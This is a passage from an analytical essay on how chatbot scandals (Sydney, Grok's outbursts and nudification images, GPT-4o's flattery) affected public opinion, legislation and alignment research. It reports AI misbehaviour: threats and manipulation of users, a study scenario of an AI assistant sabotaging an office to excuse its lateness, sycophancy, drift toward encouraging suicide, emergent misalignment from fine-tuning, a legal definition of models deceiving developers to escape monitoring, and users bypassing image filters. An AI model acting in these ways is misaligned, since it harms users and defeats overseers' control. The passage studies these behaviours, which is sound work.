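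Some readers never hear about the patch, so they miss the reassuring part of the story. Roose's transcript probably reached far more people than Microsoft's post about limiting chats to five turns.

Evidence from NASA suggests that how people inside an AI company interpret a harmless failure depends on their managers. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognized near misses more often when leaders emphasized a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Peter Madsen, who worked on the analysis, said that people naturally "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened". Tinsley blames some failures to learn on bad leadership and others on basic psychology. If leadership has the same effect at AI companies, the same scandal could make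 one company more careful and another more confident.

All of this is an inference from experiments about hurricanes and rovers, and one difference could weaken it considerably. The participants were deciding whether to take precautions for themselves or for a mission in their care. A person who reads about Grok has no such decision to make. She could act on her caution only by supporting a law, a candidate or a research budget, and someone can feel perfectly safe from Grok and still think the government should regulate it.

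### From one AI to all of them

In the second of the four steps that the hopeful view needs, people read a single failure as a sign of a general problem. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested whether American adults blame one AI system or all of them.

In the first experiment, 720 participants read a story about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Coworkers could not do their jobs, and managers scolded many of them. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to do various bad things.

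The second experiment had 684 participants and the same plot, but the assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The researchers expected these changes to make generalizing harder, because the name would lead people to see Ezal as an individual and the group they were judging was much broader.

| Group that participants rated | Average rating after ordinary conduct | Average rating after sabotage | Change |
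|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

People thought worse of AIs in general after an AI named Ezal sabotaged the office, but they thought no worse of humanity when Ezal was human. The published standard errors imply that both shifts in the ratings of AI groups were more than 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which psychologists usually call a large effect. In the first experiment, the difference between the increases for chatbot and human assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

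Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike but know from experience how much humans differ. They call the result a double standard, but it concerns only how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely to misbehave than humans.

These results support the hopeful view because they suggest that people readily generalize from one AI to others. The worry in Kokotajlo's thread was that skeptics would dismiss a misbehaving AI as an isolated case, but most of these participants apparently did not. If readers already lump all chatbots together, a company may also have trouble persuading them that a scandal reflects a fault in only one product.

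But the experiments also leave out most of what makes a chatbot scandal minor. The assistant's sabotage was intentional and did real harm to people's work. Nobody repaired the assistant afterwards, so the story had no reassuring ending. The researchers questioned participants immediately and did not follow up weeks later. They also excluded the roughly 18 percent of recruits who failed a check on whether they had read about an AI or a human, which probably left an unusually attentive sample.

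The ratings also did not measure whether participants drew the conclusion alignment researchers want, which is that developers lack a way to control more capable systems. Thinking that AIs are more likely to cheat is a more general lesson. The sabotage lowered participants' agreement that AIs deserve respectful treatment, from 4.28 to 3.65 in the second experiment, which looks more like general dislike than a judgment about control. Someone who dislikes chatbots might stop using them without thinking further about alignment.

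Other studies that Manoli and colleagues review give more mixed results. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people generalized more from an AI's mistakes in a government welfare program than from a human's. But Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found that when a decision caused harm, their 513 participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation. One explanation is that people look for a human who can properly take the blame. If they do this after a chatbot scandal, they may conclude that Microsoft or Musk was careless and demand better companies, but not necessarily alignment research.

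In an experiment with 248 participants, people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, and more severe accidents increased the blame. A scandal without victims may therefore have a smaller effect than the office sabotage did, although people would probably still generalize from it somewhat.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Polls have the opposite weakness from experiments. They measure the opinions of people who lived through the real scandals, but they cannot easily show what changed those opinions. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent by the summer of 2023.

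Sydney appeared in the eight months between the last two of those polls, but other events in that period could also have contributed to the 14-point rise, even among people who had never heard of Sydney. ChatGPT had been public for only about two weeks when the December poll was taken, and most Americans had not tried it. OpenAI then released GPT-4, well-known researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI in their work.

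The later polls don't fit a simple version of either view. Pew found 51 percent of respondents more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, a few weeks after the GPT-4o and "white genocide" scandals. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. We might expect these figures to have kept rising after 2023 if every scandal added to the public's alarm, while Pew's figure should have fallen if every scandal taught people that misbehavior was trivial. But scandals could also have made people more worried while daily use of chatbots reduced their worry by a similar amount.

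Comparing polls from 2025 and late 2026 would be even harder, because much more capable models, reports of lost jobs and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face all came in between. If concern rose over that period, nobody could tell from the figures alone how much of the increase MechaHitler caused.

Sampling error can hide small effects even when no other event is changing opinion. Suppose two polls each interview 1,000 people, about half of whom are worried. Chance alone will often produce a difference of up to about 4 points between the polls. If a scandal raised the worried share of the public by 2 points, the polls would probably miss it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, each poll would need about 9,800 people, and somewhat more once the pollster adjusts the sample to match the population.

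A daily survey would allow a better comparison. If a large one had been running during the GPT-4o episode, researchers could have compared people who answered just before the story broke with people who answered just after. Little else would have had time to change people's answers. The comparison would still show only the reaction of the first few days, and the two groups would have to be otherwise similar.

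Worry is also only one thing a scandal could change, and perhaps not the most important. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Another scandal could not raise support much above that level. Respondents also did not have to give anything up to express their support.

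Legislators care more about whether an issue will decide votes than whether it concerns people. A person can worry about AI, favor strict rules and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Pollsters can measure an issue's priority by asking people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, or by having them choose between candidates who differ on several issues. A scandal might leave concern and support for rules unchanged but raise AI's priority for a week. That brief rise could matter more for a policy window than a lasting increase in mild concern.

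### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of the polls or experiments described here isolates the effect of a harmless, quickly patched chatbot scandal. A well-designed experiment could do so by randomly assigning several thousand people to read one of five news reports:

- An ordinary story about a chatbot, in which nothing goes wrong.
- A story about a chatbot that threatens a user, with no mention of what happened next.
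- The same story, followed by the company's announcement that it has fixed the problem.
- The same story and announcement, followed by news that similar threats appeared again months later.
- The same story and announcement, with an explanation that the company did not know the underlying cause and that the chatbot did no harm only because it could not act on its threats.

Because participants would be randomly assigned a report, other news or prior interest in AI could not explain differences in their later answers. The researchers should ask both how dangerous AI feels and how probable a disaster is, since near misses may affect these differently. They should also measure how much the issue matters to participants when choosing between candidates. To find out whether any alarm leads to support for alignment research, they could ask participants to divide a fixed sum between content filters,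 compensation for victims, research into controlling more capable systems, and purposes unrelated to AI.

The most important comparison would be between people who read about the threat and its fix and people who read the ordinary story. If the first group were less worried, Gwern's fear would be right for a single scandal. If they were more worried, the patch would have reduced the alarm without erasing it. If the two groups answered about the same, such scandals might not matter much. Comparing the third and fourth reports would show whether people notice when a fix fails, which Chicago Policy Review's argument about repeated failures depends on.

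An experiment in which participants read about one scandal could not test how people react after ten. Researchers would have to send some participants a new incident every few weeks and others only the last one, then compare their reactions to it. A weaker reaction among people who had read the whole series would mean they had become habituated, while a stronger one would mean the incidents had added up, as people who hope for many small alarms expect. The researchers should also contact everyone again a month or two later, because most experiments measure opinion within half an hour, and legislation and research grants take much longer.

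## What have lawmakers and regulators done after chatbot scandals?

Officials mostly responded to harmless chatbot failures with letters and speeches, but lawmakers passed new laws after failures that harmed people. A company does not have to answer a legislator's letter. Investigators can force a company to hand over documents, and the company can be fined if it broke an existing law. A new binding rule applies to every company, including those that have not had a scandal.

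### Sydney in the official record

No regulator is known to have investigated the threats that Bing's chatbot made in February 2023. Five weeks after Roose's long conversation with it, US Senator Michael Bennet wrote to the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google's parent company, Meta and Snap about their chatbots. His letter was about children, whereas Bing's chatbot had threatened only adults. His leading examples came from Snapchat's chatbot, which had coached a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

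Microsoft's chatbot Sydney came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said that he would have taken Sydney off the market for a while, and that Microsoft's decision to keep it available had been a wake-up call for him. He argued that a developer with good values can lose control of its product to a partner that doesn't share them. That lesson is reasonable, but it concerns who runs AI companies rather than whether anyone can control the models.

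In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. Governments there signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to the worry that Sydney had raised. The declaration names no chatbot or incident. Governments had taken up alignment within nine months of Sydney, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the researchers' open letters could be better explanations for this, as with that year's polls.

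At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. The authority cited a data leak, no legal basis for using personal data, and no age check. European law already gave it power over personal data, but nobody had similar power over more dramatic chatbot behavior, such as making threats or professing love to a journalist.

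### Grok's July 2025 outburst

The quickest legal response to Grok's outburst came from Turkey. On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts because the chatbot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. The response had little to do with Grok's comments about Hitler. Insulting the president is already a crime in Turkey, so the court could act under existing law without needing a theory about AI.

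That same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission, the EU's executive, after the chatbot abused Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. It had been investigating X under that law since December 2023. But it did not open a formal investigation of Grok until January 26, 2026, more than six months after the Polish announcement and a few weeks into a worse scandal, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

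A bipartisan group of House members wrote to Musk to ask why Grok had praised Hitler. On July 14, six days after the incident, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including xAI. The scandal was not enough to delay the signing, though the timing is no evidence that anyone meant to reward xAI, since the department must have begun the purchase well before. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the contract in a letter that September. The following January, while other governments were blocking Grok over sexualized images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

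### Sexualized images and the European ban

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature, and users soon began telling it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Unlike Grok's July scandal, this one had victims, and officials reacted very differently.

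Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, also lists formal investigations by the British privacy and media regulators and the Irish data protection authority. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and its DSA investigation could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of X's worldwide annual revenue. Under this pressure, xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked such edits wherever they are illegal. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions.

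The scandal also affected a law that was already being revised, the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits a short list of AI practices. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the proposal's main changes, none of which concerns sexual images. After the scandal, 57 members of the Parliament asked the Commission to prohibit nudification apps, which digitally undress people, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*.

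The Commission wavered over whether to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the Parliament in January that an explicit ban was under consideration, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks*. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* later reported her view that existing laws, above all the DSA, already secured a degree of compliance. But on March 11 the Commission acknowledged that EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images. The last two statements can both be true, because the DSA can hold X responsible for pictures that spread on its platform without outlawing the tool that makes them.

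France and Spain pushed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included one. The Council, which represents the member governments, added the ban to its position on March 13, and two parliamentary committees followed on March 18 (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, less than a year after the scandal began, which is very fast for European legislation.

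In giving reasons for the ban, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers only to "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of AI systems that make such material, and does not name Grok. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, doesn't mention Grok either. However, the Parliament's earlier *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a briefing for a debate on January 20, presents the debate as a consequence of the Grok scandal and says members are expected to demand firmer action under both the DSA and the AI Act.

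The official documents therefore establish that Grok put the subject before the Parliament, and that the ban entered the package between November and March. They don't establish that the ban depended on Grok. The Next Web goes further, calling the ban direct fallout from the scandal and reporting that it "was never meant to be part" of the negotiations. But 444 notes that the Parliament had already demanded action against nudification apps in November 2025, before Grok had the feature. The problem also extended far beyond Grok. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found 181 nudification sites that together had more than 40 million visitors a month that winter.

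Most plausibly, Grok made an existing demand urgent while a suitable bill was moving through the legislature, which is what Kingdon calls a policy window. In July 2025, by contrast, no bill to amend the AI Act was under negotiation, and nobody had a short, popular proposal for preventing a chatbot from calling itself MechaHitler.

### What the ban requires

The ban covers two kinds of AI system. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Nor may it offer a general system, such as Grok, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it has no adequate safeguards. The regulation gives examples of safeguards:

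- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse;
- designing safe prompts and filtering what comes out;
- restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints.

Most of these measures resemble the fixes that companies chose after earlier scandals, but the provider now has to keep them working. If users find a way around a filter and somebody reports it, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the problem. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A patch that fails, as several of Microsoft's and xAI's did, would become a legal problem as well as an embarrassment.

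But a provider can comply with the law by stopping the pictures, even if no one knows why the model made them. The regulation explicitly lets developers build the underlying capability. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the bill in the Parliament, expected minimal costs for most providers because "they already comply with the ban". Since most companies already meet the rule, it will not make many of them hire alignment researchers.

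The foreseeability test also suits image editing much better than the failures that worry alignment researchers. If a chatbot edits a photo to put someone in a bikini when a user asks, anyone can repeat the request and predict the result. But Sydney's declarations of love surprised Microsoft, and xAI did not foresee how three lines about tone would change Grok's behavior. A similar rule about threats or hate speech might have caught the second occurrence of either failure, but probably not the first.

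Enforcement of the EU ban has started unevenly. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act, which limits their ability to enforce the ban, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reported from Politico's coverage.

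### Suicides and violence

In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida shot himself after discussing suicide with a chatbot made by Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law applies to companion chatbots, which are built to sustain something like a relationship with the user.

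An operator must make clear that its chatbot is not a person if a reasonable user might be misled. It must also have a published protocol for keeping the chatbot from encouraging suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals. People injured by a violation can sue.

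These duties are sensible, and each one matches something grieving families had described. Very little in them depends on how a model works inside, and a developer can meet most of them with a banner, a timer, a classifier that looks for talk of suicide, and a helpline number.

California's legislature also passed a more ambitious bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. One of these harms was putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, which is nearly a legal definition of sycophancy. Adding a timer to a chatbot would not have met that standard. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a ban on such products for minors. He may well have been right, since nobody knows how to build a chatbot incapable of flattery.

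The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children. They included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's developer. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. A year later, *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that no federal law specifically requires a company to test its chatbot for harm to children. By then Character.AI had been sued and had filed for bankruptcy, but its technology could still stay in use, because Disney had opened the bidding for a license to it at $20 million.

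On December 3, 2026, 21 prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys, also wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies after investigators had linked chatbot conversations to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes the five requests in the letters, which are not legally binding. The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could help someone commit gun violence. They also want chatbots to switch to a crisis protocol when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user rephrases a request as role play. The other three requests are for people to review high-risk conversations, for companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and for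 developers to publish and audit their firearm policies.

The prosecutors asked the companies for protocols about guns, but the problem they described is more general. They wrote that chatbots "tend to create an echo chamber, mirroring users' prompts", and can therefore validate harmful impulses. Microsoft gave almost the same explanation for Sydney in 2023, and OpenAI traced the flattery in GPT-4o to a closely related cause. To address this problem, the prosecutors could have asked the companies to measure how readily their models agree with users and to show that the tendency is falling.

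In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general sent the leading AI companies a letter warning about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asking for independent audits and better testing before release. The letter is about as close as American officials have come to treating sycophancy, the fault behind the GPT-4o scandal, as a problem in its own right. However, they wrote after deaths, not because ChatGPT had praised a user's absurd business plan.

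### Laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the first two US state laws written to address the danger of losing control of AI. If chatbot scandals had persuaded legislators to worry about that danger, these laws would be the best place to look for evidence.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law's opening findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but mention no chatbot incident. They cite the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group drew its historical lessons mainly from the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Experts' forecasts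 and the history of other industries were apparently enough for legislators to pass an alignment-related law without relying on the Sydney scandal.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. This is very close to what alignment researchers worry about, but none of the chatbot scandals would have triggered this provision. Sydney threatened its users openly, and Grok praised Hitler in public posts.

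New York's version, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came nearer to covering Sydney. Its list of reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes the way Sydney kept returning to the subject of love fairly well. But the incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Microsoft could have disputed whether Sydney's behavior was evidence of such a risk, which is much the same dispute as whether Sydney was a warning shot. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

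If a statute's findings don't mention scandals, that is only weak evidence that scandals had no influence. Legislators rarely list everything that worried them, and a sponsor who wants to look serious may prefer to cite professors. Official reasons can be misleading, as with the EU ban, which almost everyone who followed it attributes to a scandal that its text doesn't mention. The reporting rules do provide evidence against an influence, because they resemble the researchers' scenarios rather than the chatbots' actual failures.

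Advocates do use the scandals to argue for such laws. Chicago Policy Review, for instance, called for outside testing, which a bipartisan federal bill on catastrophic risks, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would establish. If the bill passes and its supporters in Congress also cite the scandals, it will be a much better example for the hopeful view than any available now.

### Do narrow rules help or get in the way?

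Someone who wants governments to take on alignment could be pleased or dismayed by all this. The pessimistic reading is that legislators have limited time and courage, and that banning nudification apps lets them tell voters they have dealt with AI. The EU package can be read this way. The law that banned the apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through the Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Four governments had enough leverage to threaten the whole package, and the concession they are known to have won was a ban on sexual images.

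However, the Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, before the scandal, so the ban did not cause it. The postponed duties also cover areas such as hiring, education and border control, which have little to do with keeping control of advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (2026) found it remarkable that the Parliament and the governments agreed on the ban at all. Perhaps the scandal used up political will that would not have gone to alignment anyway.

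California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, and SB 243, a narrow law about suicide, two weeks apart. This is evidence against the pessimistic view that narrow laws crowd out broader ones. However, different legislators had worked on the two bills with different allies, and the bills were not competing for one place in a package. The vetoed AB 1064 shows that a narrow law can displace a broader one on the same subject. It would have held companies accountable for sycophancy, but because Newsom could sign SB 243, he could reject AB 1064 and still show parents that he had acted.

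On an optimistic reading, easy cases give a regulator the staff, legal powers and practice it needs before it can handle difficult ones. The NRC could respond to Three Mile Island partly because it already had inspectors at some plants. Europe's nearest equivalent is the Commission's AI Office, which shares enforcement of the image ban with national authorities. Since August 2026 the office has also had enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must address risks that include loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An official who spends a year establishing whether Grok's safeguards work will learn something about how to demand evidence from an AI company.

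Those powers come from the 2024 AI Act, so the scandals can't be credited with them. They are also weaker than they sound. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) observes that the AI Act and SB 53 both rely mainly on companies' own tests, and that each company chooses the method and even defines the harmful behavior. An agency that has never run such tests would have trouble recognizing a flawed one.

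The optimistic reading also depends on which institution gets the work. The AI Office could apply what it learns from image filters to harder questions about models, since the same companies and some of the same staff would be involved. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive annual counts of crisis referrals, which may save lives, but its staff have no reason to ask why a chatbot encouraged a teenager toward suicide and no authority to make a developer find out.

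## Have research effort and money for alignment followed?

Researchers often cite chatbot scandals to explain why their work matters, and OpenAI and xAI both added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode. The largest funders of alignment research gave different reasons, mostly about AI systems more capable than any chatbot. But stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A researcher may mention Sydney only because readers remember it, and Sydney may have alarmed a funder who never mentions it. Dates help show whether a scandal had an influence, because it can't have prompted work that was already nearly finished when it happened.

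### Persona vectors

The clearest example of research that invokes the scandals is *Persona Vectors*, which Anthropic published in the summer of 2025. In it, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues describe a way to measure and adjust a model's character traits. Anthropic's announcement began with Sydney's threats and declarations of love and with Grok briefly identifying as MechaHitler. The paper examines what changes inside a model when its character changes, which neither Microsoft nor xAI had explained about its own chatbot.

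A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they have found that some traits correspond roughly to directions in that space. To find the direction for a trait, they need only a description of it in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The procedure has four steps:

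1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts. For the trait "evil", *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later paper on the same technique, lists a prompt that tells the model to prioritize cruelty and a partner that tells it to prioritize kindness and helpfulness.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both prompts and record its activations as it answers.
3. Average the activations for each set of answers.
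4. Subtract the neutral average from the trait average. The difference is the persona vector, v.

A developer can then monitor the trait by computing (h · v)/‖v‖, which measures how far the current activations, h, extend along v. If a chatbot moved far along the "evil" vector during a conversation, the developer could notice before anyone posted a screenshot. The developer can also suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model writes. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer has to do it for every reply.

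Preventing a trait during training works the opposite way. Suppose a developer's training data contain a lot of flattery. Training normally changes the model until its responses are as flattering as the data. In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the activations throughout training, so the model already flatters and training changes it less. The developer then removes the vector. With invented numbers, if the model starts at 1 on a scale of flattery and the data are at 5, ordinary training raises the model by 4. If the vector supplies 3 of those 4 points, training adds only 1, and the model ends at 2 once the vector is removed.

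Chen and colleagues found that a model showed a trait more strongly when training had moved it further along that trait's vector. They recommended preventative steering because it damaged a model's general knowledge less than subtracting the vector after training did.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested that recommendation on three small open models. Training the models on data full of sycophancy or of hallucination (made-up facts) raised their scores for the trait from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The strongest preventative steering tested helped, but it usually left much of the trait in place. Sycophancy scores ended at 28 percent in one model and at 60 and 76 percent in the other two, while hallucination scores stayed between 70 and 95 percent.

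Steering also had unintended effects. Steering against hallucination made the models far more likely to refuse harmful requests. In the largest model, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 91 to 6 percent. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In one model, it raised the success rate of those attacks from 8 to 12 percent, but its results on a different safety test improved slightly. General knowledge hardly changed in any of these cases, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones are unlikely to be.

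Sycophancy may not be a single direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no direction that reliably controlled whether a model gave in when a user pushed back. It also cites work that separates flattering agreement from flattering praise, so a vector for one might have little effect on the other.

Grok's outburst came about three weeks before Chen and colleagues published, so it can't have prompted their project. Sydney might have, but its mention in the announcement doesn't establish this, since any writer looking for a famous case of a chatbot changing character would choose Sydney.

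*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, explains more about what Sydney may have been doing. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pranksters, and compared the activations. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant character. Coding and practical questions kept a model close to that character, but emotional distress and demands that the model reflect on its own nature pushed it away. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, one model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range prevented this.

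Roose's conversation with Sydney, in which he asked about its rules and its shadow self, was very similar to the kind that Lu and colleagues found risky. Their work suggests how long sessions may have confused the model, which Microsoft had described only vaguely. They did not test Bing's model, so the explanation is tentative, but it is the sort that alignment researchers hoped the scandals would lead to.

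### Sycophancy research after April 2025

Researchers were studying sycophancy well before users posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. The GPT-4o scandal gave the field an example that any reader would recognize. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) examines how people solve problems with a chatbot that echoes their mistaken beliefs or one that corrects them. It states that the incident "highlighted the urgency" of measuring what sycophancy does to users.

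Other work was probably under way before OpenAI's rollback, since *ELEPHANT* (2025) appeared in May, within weeks of it. The paper argues that sycophancy includes protecting a person's self-image, which a test of factual answers would miss. It tested eight models on requests for advice and found that they offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases. It also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 42 percent of the time on average, with a range from 18 to 65 percent.

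*ELEPHANT* also found that the human preference data used to train chatbots tend to reward this behavior. OpenAI had blamed its scandal partly on a new signal from thumbs-up ratings. If ordinary preference data have the same flaw, removing that signal would reduce sycophancy but not remove its source.

Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that leading models endorse users' actions much more often than other people do, and they also tested how this affects users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted that model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person, which may explain part of the effect. This is a problem for companies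 that judge their models by user ratings, because users gave higher ratings to worse advice.

More research has not clearly produced less sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but chance could explain the increase (p = 0.136). OpenAI's own test showed an improvement in GPT-5, but it measured something different, and an industry average can hide one company's progress. The 2026 study also gives some reason for calm, because even chatbots that the researchers made more sycophantic did not polarize people's choices.

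Commercial demand works in the opposite direction. After users complained about GPT-5's colder manner, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the company also announced in October 2025 that a new version of ChatGPT would let people choose a personality closer to the one they had liked in GPT-4o.

### An experiment that made the outbursts more interesting

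Some of the research most relevant to Grok's outburst began with a laboratory result from February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general. They named this effect emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a small set of chosen questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

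Betley and colleagues also ran comparison cases, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and it apparently mattered that the assistant was giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon repeated and extended the experiment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also caused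 misalignment, even though a reward is only a number, with no example of malice to copy.

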